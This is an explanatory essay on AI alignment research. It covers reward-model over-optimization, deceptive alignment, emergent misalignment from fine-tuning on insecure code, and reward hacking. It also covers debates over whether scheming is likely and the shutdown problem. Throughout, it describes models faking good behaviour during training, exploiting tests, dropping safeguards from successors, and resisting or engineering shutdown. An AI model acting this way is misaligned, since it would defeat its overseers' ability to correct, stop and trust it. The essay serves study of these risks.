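In best-of-*n* sampling, another way of optimizing, a model writes *n* answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. According to *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026), for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, the reward of the chosen answer can grow no faster than a power of log *n*. For these rewards, best-of-*n* sampling therefore can't produce arbitrarily high scores with almost no KL divergence, though the chosen answers may still be poor.

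### What Gao and colleagues measured

In 2022, Gao and colleagues used models from the GPT-3 family to test how far developers can optimize against a reward model before the results get worse. Asking people to judge enough answers would have been very expensive, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human judgment. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the team used 90% of those labels to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and recorded the gold model's scores for its answers.

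They optimized by best-of-*n* sampling and by reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself. For best-of-*n* the KL divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, or about 5.9 for *n* = 1,000. With *d* as the square root of the KL divergence, and the starting gold reward set to zero, the curves that fitted best were

best-of-*n*: gold reward = *d*(*a* − *b* *d*)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*)

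where *a* and *b* are positive constants that the experimenters estimate separately for each method. Both curves rise and then fall. Setting the derivative to zero puts the best-of-*n* peak at *d* = *a*/(2*b*), and by *d* = *a*/*b* the whole gain has gone. For reinforcement learning the peak lies at *d* = exp(*a*/*b* − 1). Gao and colleagues chose these formulas because they fitted and did not derive them from a theory. They note that the second probably fails near *d* = 0, where its slope is infinite. But they settled on the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000 and then tested it up to *n* = 60,000, where it still held. A curve that predicts results nobody has yet seen is better evidence than one that only summarizes old data.

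Some findings were unexpected. The team had thought a larger language model might over-optimize much sooner, but the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping training early, and didn't improve the best reward achievable at a given KL. Reinforcement learning also needed a much higher KL than best-of-*n* to reach the same reward, so a KL that is safe for one method can't be assumed safe for the other. As expected, larger proxies and more data helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance.

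Gao and colleagues used Manheim and Garrabrant's forms to interpret the curves. If normal, independent noise were the only problem, the gold reward would keep rising with the proxy reward, but it fell. They attribute the fall, and hence most of the *b* term, to the extremal form, and part of *a* to ordinary noise. Theory helps a reader of experimental results here by showing that such noise alone can't explain the shape of the curve.

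Kwa and colleagues later tested two open reward models on tens of thousands of sampled texts. The rewards looked mostly light-tailed, though one test on random text was ambiguous. They also searched for texts with unusually high rewards, but a model that produced the best of these 1% of the time would move about 13 units of KL from the original for almost no extra reward. By their theorem, errors that are light-tailed and independent of the true value should prevent over-optimization, yet Gao and colleagues had observed it. Kwa and colleagues think the errors are not independent, because text that a proxy overrates may have features that people dislike. They also mention that OpenAI's reward models might have had heavier tails than the open ones, or that a better search might find heavy tails in the open ones too.

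An example in their paper shows how much independence matters. Suppose *V* is standard normal and the score equals *V*, except that mediocre options, those with *V* between −1 and 1, get a normal error with variance 4. The error has light tails and averages zero at every level of *V*, so the score looks sound by the usual checks. But nearly all the very high scores belong to mediocre options with large positive errors, so the expected value stays bounded however hard one selects. If the same error applied to every option, the expected value would grow without limit.

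### Newer versions of the curves

Rafailov and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model. They had no gold model, so they used GPT-4's judgments of which answer was better instead.

Gao and colleagues had varied the amount of training data but found no clean law for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They started from a simple mathematical model in which a developer chooses among options with normally distributed rewards, using *M* comparisons and a KL budget of *K*. They proved that the achievable gain grows roughly like

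√min(log *M*, *K*).

The gain stops growing once *K* passes about log *M*, so the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. Each doubling of the data then allows only a small, fixed increase in safe optimization.

Aouad and colleagues tested the part of the law about data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, using between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. That 500-fold increase in data raises √log *M* by only about 40%. For the smallest proxy, √log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold reward, against 57.1% for *M* itself. Plain log *M* explained 99.0%, almost as much, so the results for that proxy don't really distinguish the two. The square root fit better in tests on the larger proxies with noise-free labels. They have not yet tested the law with human preferences or by training a language model against the proxies.

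Other recent results are less consistent across model sizes. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), one training method led to severe over-optimization in a model with 2.8 billion parameters, while similar KL values caused no immediate collapse in models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion. No one could have inferred a safe KL value for the middle model from the other two.

Optimizing a flawed proxy can reduce the true reward from the start. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a small example with a few possible outputs and two flawed proxies. The average true reward is 0.31 before any selection. When the proxy overrates rare, bad outputs, best-of-*n* first raises the true reward to about 0.68 and then lowers it towards 0.10. When the proxy's worst error is on an output that is already common, the true reward falls immediately. A reviewer who has learned to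 expect a rise followed by a fall could wrongly assume that a little optimization is always safe.

### Whether there is a peak, and where it lies

A reviewer can learn from theory that a score can rise while performance on the intended goal falls, why this might happen, and which assumptions would rule it out. Experiments are needed to check whether those assumptions hold for a given reward model. Someone who knew only the theorem about light tails, and saw that the open reward models had light tails, might have concluded that over-optimization wouldn't occur. Kwa and colleagues avoided that mistake partly because they had Gao's measurements to explain.

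The location of the peak depends even more on measurement. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) gives a formula for it in a simple case, where a reward model scores correct and incorrect answers and each group's scores follow a bell curve. Let correct answers have the higher mean, by *m*, and let incorrect answers have the larger standard deviation, by *s*. Best-of-*n* then improves accuracy at first and later reduces it, with the turn at roughly

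*n* = exp(*m*² / (2*s*²)).

If *m* = 1, the peak comes at about 7 samples when *s* = 0.5 and at about 3,000 when *s* = 0.25. The formula explains why the peak exists and what moves it, but a twofold error in estimating *s* can change the answer by a factor of about 400. The formula is an approximation for large *n*, so the figure of 7 is rough even if the inputs are exact.

*Whether or Where?* (2026) asks separately whether harder selection will eventually favour bad answers and, if so, at what *n* the damage begins. Its method needs answers whose true quality people already know. Gao and colleagues could see the gold reward fall because they had built the gold model. A reviewer who reads about a higher honesty score usually sees only the proxy, which keeps rising after the gold reward peaks. Gao and colleagues' setup also left out the gap between what human labellers choose and what people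 want, so a real score has a source of error that their curves don't include.

Reviewers can also learn to distrust measured success without theoretical training. Goodhart's original remark was about monetary policy, and machine-learning researchers had met the problem in practice long before they had theorems about tails. Kwa and colleagues recall an agent from 2016 that got a high score in a racing video game without finishing the course. Anyone who has trained a model like that has good reason to distrust a rising score. Theory helps more with the next step, working out which kind of failure is likely and what evidence would reveal it. But a reviewer can learn the four forms and the algebra of the normal case in a few days, so this example doesn't support a long theoretical education over a short one combined with experiments.

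The 2022 experiments, however, contain no evidence about the adversarial form. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy strategically, and warned that the curves might not hold for models that could.

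## Deception: what theory predicted and what experiments added

Theorists had worked out how a stronger model might come to manipulate its own training three years before Gao and colleagues ran their experiments. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) examines what happens when training produces a system that is itself an optimizer. It defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't search for anything; its designer did the optimizing.

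Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters to improve its score, so it is an optimizer in this sense. The network it finds might also be an optimizer, for instance because planning ahead helps with the task. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimizer. Programmers choose the training objective, but nobody writes down the objective the network ends up with, and the two can differ. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, yet many people decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues offer this as an evocative analogy that won't survive close scrutiny.

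In a simpler example, an agent learns to find the door in a maze. If every door in training is red, "go to the door" and "go to something red" earn the same reward. The two goals lead to different behavior only in a maze with blue doors and red objects. A tester can catch this mistake by repainting the doors, because the agent isn't hiding anything.

### The conditions for deceptive alignment

With enough training in varied settings, a network should eventually contain a good deal of information about what training rewards. Hubinger and colleagues point out that this information could become part of the network's goal, or it could become part of what the network knows about the world while its goal stays as it was. In the second case the network might perform well only so that training leaves its goal alone. This is deceptive alignment, and the paper gives three conditions for it:

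1. The network's goal extends past the current update to its parameters. Otherwise it has no reason to care what later versions of itself will do.
2. The network knows that training is selecting it for something, and has some idea what. Otherwise it has no reason to give up anything now for the sake of later.
3. The network expects the pressure to end, either because training will stop or because it can escape. This expectation can be mistaken and still produce the behaviour.

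The paper illustrates the incentive with an agent on a small grid. Training rewards the agent for reaching corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B as often as possible over five episodes. Training can correct the agent only in the first two. If it goes to B in the first episode, training replaces its goal and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two episodes and B in the remaining three, it reaches B three times.

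Hiding the difference between training and use doesn't completely remove the incentive to deceive. An agent that can't tell which episode it is in does best by choosing at random, going to B a little more than half the time. But in this example, that strategy would give the agent away during training more than three quarters of the time, so hiding the difference would still help the developers a great deal.

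Hubinger and colleagues gave reasons why training might or might not produce deceptive networks, without claiming that it usually will. A deceptive network has to spend some of its computation looking for chances to defect, so training that favours fast networks should favour honest ones. But a deceptive network can use information in its surroundings to work out what training rewards, while a network with the right goal built in has to store the whole goal. Training that favours compact networks might therefore favour deception. They called this analysis speculative.

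### Questions for a reassuring result

Suppose an AI-written paper reports that a new model behaved well in 10,000 test cases. That is what a reviewer would see if the model had the intended goal, and also if it only knew what the testers wanted. The three conditions suggest what to ask for:

- Did training reward the model for results that depend on many sessions or a long stretch of time?
- What did the model know about its training, and could it tell the tests from real use? Hubinger and colleagues list possible clues, including simulated surroundings, the length of a run, and whether the model has a good opportunity to misbehave.
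- Did any test give the model reason to think that nobody would correct it afterwards?
- If an earlier failure disappeared with more training, did the goal change or did the model get better at avoiding detection?

Hubinger and colleagues raise the last possibility themselves, noting that an update after a failed deception could improve the network's planning until it no longer makes noticeable mistakes. This possibility applies to the near-zero blackmail rates that Leike reported, although it doesn't show that his team's training failed.

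A reviewer can also use the conditions to tell when deception is less of a concern, which makes the theory much more useful than one that made every good result suspicious. For example, an image classifier that has no information about its own training does not meet the second condition, so a reviewer can take its test results roughly at face value.

Most of these questions are about how a model was made, and a reviewer can't answer them from the model's outputs alone. Carlsmith thinks evidence about that process matters more as reviewers become less able to judge the work itself.

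### What experiments confirmed

Since 2024, experiments have found language models behaving strategically during training. Theorists claim these results as confirmation, and they have a good case. "Risks from Learned Optimization" described the incentive for such behavior in 2019, when researchers had no model that clearly met the conditions for it.

The experiments differed from the theory in some details. Hubinger and colleagues were mainly worried about models that had learned the wrong goal in training, whereas these models were largely protecting preferences their developers had given them, such as a reluctance to help with harmful requests. The models also did some of their reasoning in text that researchers could read, and that reasoning wasn't especially deep. Behaviour can't show that a language model runs the internal search described in the 2019 paper, because the paper defines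 an optimizer by its internal structure. The experiments therefore support the argument about incentives better than the account of what happens inside the network.

### A finding that theory had not supplied

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found a kind of misalignment they had not been looking for. To find out whether models can describe behaviour they have learned, they had fine-tuned models (trained finished models further on a narrow set of examples) to write code with security holes and not tell the user. When the team asked the models whether they were aligned with human values, the models gave themselves low scores, so the team checked whether the scores were accurate.

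The models turned out to misbehave on questions that had nothing to do with code. They said that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment. It was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open coding model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Emergent Misalignment*, described the controls that narrowed down the cause:

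| Fine-tuning data | Misbehaviour on unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Insecure code, with the user not told | Yes, but not consistently |
| Secure code | No |
| Insecure code that the user requests for a security class | No |
| Insecure code only when a trigger is present | Only when the trigger is present |
| Lists of numbers with bad associations, such as 666 | Some |

Even the worst models often behaved normally, giving misaligned answers to a question about ruling the world only about half the time. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a later experiment with different data. Fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%.

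The trigger result matters for reviewers who learned about deception from the 2019 paper. The model passes every test that lacks the trigger, without needing a long-term goal or any awareness that it is being tested. These models behaved like cartoon villains and, as Mowshowitz notes, weren't strategically trying to fool anybody. A reviewer who checked only for the three conditions could find none of them and pass a badly misaligned model.

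Before publishing, the team gave researchers who didn't know the results a long list of possible experimental outcomes, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. According to Owain Evans, a co-author, the researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the praise of Hitler and the hostility to humans. When people on Twitter said they had expected the results all along, Evans could point to the survey.

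Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had spent two decades on alignment theory, said "I wouldn't have called this outcome". He thought it was possibly the best AI news of 2025 so far, because it suggested that models tie many good things together, from secure code to kindness. Training that strengthens one of them might then strengthen the rest, just as training that damages one can damage the rest. In *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call the result a minor positive update. They doubt that a model's concept of goodness is accurate enough for a superintelligence to pursue, or that a model that can play a good character is actually motivated by goodness.

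Some theorists reply that they always expected training to generalize in strange ways, and that this is one more example. That is fair, but almost any odd result would have confirmed their expectation. Mowshowitz gives only a little credit to a commenter who predicted that changing some of a model's preferences would unpredictably disturb others. The work he found that came closest to anticipating the result was a 2024 experimental paper, which showed that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls whether it refuses requests. Even that paper gave no reason to expect a model trained on bad code to start praising dictators.

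### Why narrow training spreads

One early explanation was that fine-tuning on insecure code reverses what the developers had taught the model. The number lists are evidence against this, since OpenAI presumably never trained GPT-4o to avoid 666. Betley and colleagues also found the effect in base models, which have not been trained as assistants.

A more popular explanation is that models learn about many kinds of character from their original training text, and that fine-tuning makes one more prominent. Someone who secretly sabotages code is probably malicious in other ways, but a teacher might write the same code for a security class. When OpenAI replicated the study, the model wrote in its reasoning that it needed to adopt a "bad boy persona", according to Zershaaneh Qureshi's interview with Evans. Evans's team also fine-tuned a model on 90 harmless facts about someone's life, such as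 a favourite composer. A reviewer checking these examples one at a time would have found nothing wrong with them, but together they matched Hitler, and the model began to identify as him.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tested the idea by intervening inside a model. The experimenters found a small set of directions in the model's internal activity that existed before any fine-tuning and that four unrelated kinds of bad data all drew on. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had never been trained on bad data raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. Spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more subjects made the misalignment worse, though one might reasonably have expected it to dilute the effect.

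In slides from a talk, Soligo (2025) reported that models fine-tuned on insecure code, bad medical advice and extreme sports learned very similar internal directions, and that removing one direction could realign all of them. Models can learn to misbehave in only one area, but training tends to produce broader misbehavior, and mixing in good advice on other subjects didn't prevent this. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could predict a model's alignment scores on particular questions after fine-tuning from how it had processed those questions beforehand.

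*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) says that researchers still disagree about why misalignment spreads, because their models and training set-ups differ too much for them to test their explanations against each other. It also cites evidence that measured misalignment varies considerably when different judges score the same answers, and that the usual measure doesn't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability.

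A repair can also look better than it is when judged by a single test. In the Llama-3.3-70B experiment, steering the misaligned model's internal activity towards honesty raised its score on an honesty test to 79.4%, compared with 56.3% for the original aligned model. But 24.2% of its answers to the other questions were still misaligned.

### When cheating spreads

In late 2025, Anthropic reported a related effect from reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Some models learned to reward hack, which means getting credit by exploiting flaws in the tests without doing the task properly. These models then became misaligned in other settings. When the training instructions presented the exploits as acceptable, the models still learned to exploit the tests, but the wider misalignment mostly did not appear.

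This complicates the distinction a reviewer might draw from the four forms of Goodhart's law between a model that merely exploits a flawed test and one that schemes. The first can develop into something closer to the second, so a harmless-looking exploit deserves more attention than the lost score alone would justify. The framing result resembles the security-class control. In both cases the model learns the same act, but the act's implications about the sort of character who would do it change.

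Researchers now call the framing method inoculation prompting, and it isn't reliable yet. In a separate paper, Anthropic researchers could only roughly predict which prompts would work, and longer training sometimes weakened the effect. Reviewers therefore can't assume that a dataset is safe just because its instructions excuse the bad behaviour in it.

### The counting argument

Theorists have also tried to estimate how likely scheming is before anyone tests a particular model, often with a counting argument. In its general form, as *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) describes it, there are many more Xs than Ys, so without a good reason to expect a Y, one should expect an X. Carlsmith set out a version for scheming in *Scheming AIs* (2023). In this version, a model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward, while a schemer can have almost any long-term goal,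 because it can earn high reward now and pursue the goal later. There are therefore more possible schemers than non-schemers.

Carlsmith preferred a "hazy" version of this argument to the strict form, which he didn't fully endorse. In the hazy version, there seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves real weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. Considering all the arguments together, he gave about a 25% probability that a model would be performing well partly in order to gain power later, if it were goal-directed, somewhat better than human, aware of its situation, and trained by ordinary methods on long and varied tasks.

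When a test is weak, a reviewer's conclusion depends almost entirely on a prior estimate like this one. Suppose a model that isn't scheming always passes an honesty test and a scheming model passes it 90% of the time (the figures are made up). A reviewer who started with a 25% estimate of scheming should lower it only to 23% after a pass. If scheming models passed only 1% of the time, the same reviewer should lower it to about 0.3%.

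Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, answered with a parody that uses the same reasoning to conclude that training should nearly always produce networks that only memorize their training examples. A network that generalizes has to compute something fairly specific on other inputs, while one that memorizes can do anything there, so there are far more ways to memorize. Yet one network they cite learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples and generalized to other pairs. It did so even though there are 100 million possible pairs and 19,999 possible sums, which means that almost every function that fits the examples gets almost everything else wrong.

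To show that bad networks can be built, Belrose and Pope cite experiments in which researchers deliberately trained networks to do well on the training examples but no better than chance on new ones. These networks were often close to the good ones that ordinary training finds. Belrose and Pope conclude that training strongly favors some networks over others, so it is a mistake to treat every possibility as equally likely. They put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously in future AI systems at perhaps 0.1% or less. Alex Turner, whose memo on the subject drew on a draft of their essay, thinks that arguments that assume equal likelihood reflect deeper confusions in the field.

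Hubinger replied that the parody is mathematically mistaken because it counts functions rather than the programs that implement them. Suppose every program is 1,000 bits long, a simple rule takes 50 bits, and memorizing the examples takes 500. The remaining bits can be anything, so 2<sup>950</sup> programs follow the rule and only 2<sup>500</sup> memorize. A program picked at random from those that fit the examples would almost certainly follow the rule. Counting programs correctly predicts that networks generalize, so the parody doesn't refute it.

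The correction makes counting defensible as a method, but it doesn't establish how common schemers are. That now depends on how many bits it takes to specify a schemer and an honest model, and on whether training behaves like a random choice among short programs. Belrose found this version even worse than the original because it relies on an idealized learning procedure that no physical computer can run, and assumes that gradient descent behaves similarly. Hubinger agreed that it would be better to count settings of a real network's parameters, but said nobody understands them well enough to do so effectively.

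Carlsmith welcomed the criticism but disputed part of it. He argued that knowing training avoids memorization doesn't show that it avoids scheming. If a town has a thousand Chinese restaurants and one Indian one, and you know nothing about Bob's tastes, you should expect that he ate Chinese food. Learning that he prefers golf to the cinema, even though the town has more cinemas than golf courses, tells you little about what he ate. But Carlsmith agreed that direct evidence about what training favors would quickly outweigh any argument from counting.

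In an experiment raised in later discussion of the essay, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a video-game level, and it learned to run right instead. Moving the coin in only a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed the problem, although countless strange goals would still have fitted the examples. A commenter objected that the agent was far too simple to scheme. A model that could scheme would fit the training examples whatever its goal, because giving the right answers until training ended would be the best way to serve any goal. The experiment is therefore good evidence about models that don't meet Hubinger and colleagues' conditions, but much weaker evidence about models that do.

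### What each kind of training would have predicted

At the start of 2024, a reviewer who had studied the 2019 paper would have expected that a capable model might behave well because it knew it was in training. A reviewer who had worked only with the models of a few years earlier would have had much less reason to suspect this, since those models showed little sign of meeting the conditions for such behavior. This is good evidence that theory can help researchers find a useful question before any experiment does.

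The counting argument is a less encouraging example of theoretical training. People who had thought hard about it arrived at estimates of 25% and of 0.1% or less. The estimates describe slightly different cases, but that doesn't explain a factor of 250. Studying the dispute would teach someone why a uniform count is unreliable and what evidence would help, but not which estimate to use in a safety assessment.

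Theory would have led a reviewer of the insecure-code models to look for hidden goals and awareness of training, but neither was the problem. An experimenter might have done no better at first. One commenter whom Mowshowitz quotes had expected the models to lose some general ability and perhaps offer to hack things, which is roughly what experience with fine-tuning would suggest. But an experimenter could easily ask the models about other subjects, and Betley and colleagues found the effect by following up a strange answer. Their survey doesn't show whether theorists or experimenters would have been less surprised, because Evans's summary reports all the researchers' reactions together.

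## Reflective stability: whether safe behaviour survives self-modification

Betley and colleagues changed a model and then tested the changed version. A more capable system might change itself, or write the training code for the model that replaces it, and researchers could then learn little about the result from tests of the original. A goal or safeguard is reflectively stable if the system would keep it when modifying itself or building its replacement.

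Suppose a scheduling agent has the goal of making deliveries on time, and its operators want to change the goal to saving fuel. The agent can predict that a fuel-saving version of itself would deliver late more often. That outcome is worse by its present goal, so it has a reason to avoid the change. Suppose the operators have also told it to ask before spending more than £100. Asking causes delays, so the agent has a reason to leave that rule out of any successor it writes. It therefore has reason to preserve its goal and drop the safeguard, but operators who may have chosen the wrong goal need to be able to change the goal while keeping the safeguard. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) point out in *Corrigibility* that even if the agent understood that its programmers had intended something else, it would still judge the change by the goal it has.

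### Twenty handovers

Reflective stability matters more when AI systems help build and evaluate their successors. Bowkis and colleagues examine a plan in which each generation of research agents supplies the evidence for trusting the next.

Suppose each handover independently preserves some safety property with probability 0.98. The property then survives twenty handovers with probability 0.98<sup>20</sup>, or about 0.67. For it to survive all twenty with probability 0.98, each handover would have to preserve it with probability of about 0.999.

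The 0.98 is made up, and the result depends as much on the other assumptions. If every handover relies on one method, which has a 98% chance of always working and otherwise fails, the property survives with probability 0.98 however long the chain is. Shared assumptions would help here, although they made ten reassuring papers much weaker evidence than they looked. But handovers may become riskier as systems get harder to understand. If the risk starts at 2% and grows by a tenth with each handover, the chance of getting through all twenty is about 0.30.

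The calculation also assumes that nobody fixes the lapses. If people caught and fixed nine in ten, the chance would rise from 0.67 to about 0.96. They can do this only if the system accepts correction, so that property is especially important to preserve.

### Trusting a successor by proof

The strictest way to secure a handover is to require a mathematical proof that the successor is safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff found an obstacle to this in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013).

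In a simplified version of their set-up, an agent reasons in a formal theory *T*, such as the standard axioms of arithmetic plus some facts about the world. It acts only if it can prove in *T* that the action is safe. The agent is considering building a successor that follows the same rule. It can't list everything the successor will do, because the successor is meant to handle situations the agent hasn't worked through.

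Write *T* ⊢ φ for "*T* proves φ", and □φ for the statement, inside the theory, that *T* contains a proof of φ. The logician Martin Löb proved in 1955 that for any statement φ,

if *T* ⊢ (□φ → φ), then *T* ⊢ φ.

A theory can prove "if φ has a proof, then φ is true" only when it can already prove φ. This is surprising because anyone who uses a theory presumably believes that whatever it proves is true.

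The proof uses a self-referring sentence ψ, constructed so that *T* proves ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ). If *T* proves ψ, then it also proves □ψ → φ. It proves □ψ as well, because it can verify its own proofs, and so it proves φ. This reasoning can be carried out inside *T*, so *T* proves □ψ → □φ. Now suppose that *T* also proves □φ → φ. Then *T* proves □ψ → φ, which is equivalent to ψ. So *T* proves ψ, hence □ψ, and therefore φ.

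Let φ be "action *b* is safe". The agent knows that its successor will take *b* only if *T* proves φ, so it can prove that if the successor takes *b*, then □φ. To conclude that *b* is safe, it also needs □φ → φ. By Löb's theorem, it can prove □φ → φ only if it can prove φ, so it would have to check each of the successor's possible actions in advance. The agent faces the same problem in trusting itself tomorrow. With 0 = 1 in place of φ, the theorem gives Kurt Gödel's earlier result that a consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

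The obstacle is only that the agent can't assure itself that its successor is safe. The successor may still be safe. The theory may be sound, and an outsider with a stronger theory could verify both agents.

Theorists have found several ways round this problem, but each has a drawback. An agent can use a stronger theory, made by adding to *T* the assumption that whatever *T* proves is true. It can then approve a successor that reasons in *T*, but that successor can approve only agents with a still weaker theory. An agent that starts twenty levels up can oversee twenty handovers, but each generation reasons in a weaker theory than its parent, when ideally its theory would be at least as strong. Some constructions never run out of levels, but agents built this way can postpone a task for ever, because each version trusts a later one to do it.

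A simpler option is to fix the logic permanently. The agent then checks only that its successor will never act without a proof in *T* and will pass the same rule on. This prevents any descendant from improving its logic, and the agent still has to take *T* on trust. Another option is to use probabilities instead of proof. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues described a procedure for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that learns to trust its own later beliefs. Its guarantees hold only in the long run, and it is far too slow to use.

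### The shutdown button

Soares and colleagues call an AI system corrigible if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to correct it, doesn't deceive them, tends to repair safety measures that break, and preserves all this in any system it creates. They studied a small part of the problem, in which an agent takes an action, observes whether the programmers have pressed a shutdown button, and then acts again. They wanted a utility function, a rule that scores every outcome, under which the agent would

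- shut down when someone presses the button;
- not try to prevent the press;
- not try to cause it;
- build other agents only if they also obey shutdown commands;
- otherwise pursue its normal goal.

The obvious approach is to give the agent its normal score if nobody presses the button and a fixed reward for shutting down if somebody does, but this can give it a reason to influence whether the button is pressed. Suppose that finishing the job is worth 10, shutting down is worth 4, and the chance of a press is one half, so the agent expects 7. If deceiving the programmers reduces the value of the job to 9 and the chance of a press to 0.1, the agent expects 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4 = 8.5, so it does better by deceiving them. If the shutdown reward is 20 instead, the agent does better when the button is pressed, and it might do something alarming on purpose so that the programmers press it.

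Soares and colleagues then examined utility indifference, a technique that Stuart Armstrong, one of the co-authors, had devised to balance the two cases. Let *N* be the normal score, *S* the score for shutting down properly, and *a* the agent's first action. The agent receives *N* if nobody presses the button and *S* + *f*(*a*) if somebody does, where

*f*(*a*) = E[*N* | no press, *a*] − E[*S* | press, *a*]

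and E stands for the expected value. The adjustment pays the agent for the work it would have done, and takes away whatever it expected to gain from shutting down. Its expected total is therefore the same whether or not a press comes, and it won't pay anything to change the odds. Since *f* doesn't depend on the agent's final action, the agent still shuts down after a press.

This gives the agent no incentive to build successors that shut down safely. Suppose the agent is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. Adding a command that halts the machines at shutdown takes slightly longer and lowers the project's value from 100 to 99. Without the command, the machines would keep running after a shutdown, which *S* scores at −1,000. But *f* compensates the agent for any loss in *S*, so the agent expects 100 without the command and 99 with it, and leaves it out. Soares and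 colleagues prove that the agent would leave the command out no matter how small the saving or how large the harm.

They also found that the agent might arrange its own shutdown to avoid bad news. In their example, the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so its expected payoff from just watching the coin is 5. But the agent could build a small arm that presses the shutdown button on tails. The button would then stay unpressed only if the coin landed heads, so the formula gives this plan a value of 10, as though shutting down after tails prevented the coin from landing tails.

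Soares and colleagues thought that a different treatment of counterfactuals might fix the coin problem, but were less hopeful about the problem with successors. An agent that behaves exactly like an ordinary maximizer until someone presses the button won't give up any normal value to keep the button working. Telling it to preserve the button above all else doesn't solve this either, because it might use enormous resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down. A variant of Armstrong's method avoids the failure with successors, but makes the agent act as if it had false beliefs and take bad gambles. The paper leaves the problem unsolved.

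The successor problem now has a practical counterpart. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that stopping an agent may not stop work that it has delegated to other agents or scheduled for later. A program could even start a task when the agent's regular signal stops. The paper recommends that the test environment log everything each agent starts in records the agents cannot alter.

### Agents with no preference about when they stop

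Soares and colleagues suggested that a solution might have to abandon utility maximization. The philosopher Elliott Thornley has pursued one way of doing so. According to Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Thornley first proved a theorem with six assumptions. Five are fairly standard principles of rational choice, and the sixth is that the agent cares only about what follows, not about whether it has tampered with the shutdown button. Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if the button stays unpressed will reliably try to prevent the press, and one that prefers what it expects after a press will try to cause one.

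The theorem leaves room for an agent that has no preference either way. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley proposes training agents to lack any preference between trajectories of different lengths, where a trajectory is everything that happens until shutdown. Lacking a preference differs from being indifferent. Someone indifferent between two jobs will take whichever offers an extra pound, but someone with no settled preference between being a lawyer and being a musician may not be swayed by that pound. The agent can still be useful because it can prefer one five-hour plan to another. But it shouldn't use resources to make a ten-hour run more likely than a five-hour one, which resisting shutdown usually involves. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proves that with some further conditions such an agent maximizes expected utility while ignoring how likely each length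 is.

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) train this behaviour in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* with a reward that shrinks when an agent keeps choosing trajectories of the same length. The agent learns to vary the length at random while still doing as well as it can at whichever length it gets. The method produced nearly ideal behaviour in small grid worlds where an agent collects coins and can press a button to prolong the run. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the work to language models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*.

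Thorstad objects that the method has a high "safety tax", meaning a loss of performance in return for safety. Suppose an agent could collect 1 coin in a short run or 100 in a long one. An ordinary agent prolongs the run and gets 100. A neutral agent chooses each length half the time and averages 50.5, yet it gets the maximum usefulness score because the measure compares agents only on runs of the same length. The loss grows without limit as coins are added to the long run. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

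Thorstad also doubts that the theorem supports fears of catastrophe. His dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when he asks. Similarly, an agent that cares about people's wishes could treat an urgent request to stop as evidence that carrying on would be harmful. Soares and colleagues had considered a related idea and thought it insufficient. They imagine an agent that is unsure what satisfies people and tries to find out. Its programmers expect to control it by saying they are dissatisfied, but the agent works out which drugs satisfy people most and resists being turned off while it administers them. Its uncertainty about what people want doesn't help if the programmers made a mistake in specifying how it should find out. Thorstad would reply that someone still has to show that future agents will make errors this extreme, because the theorem doesn't.

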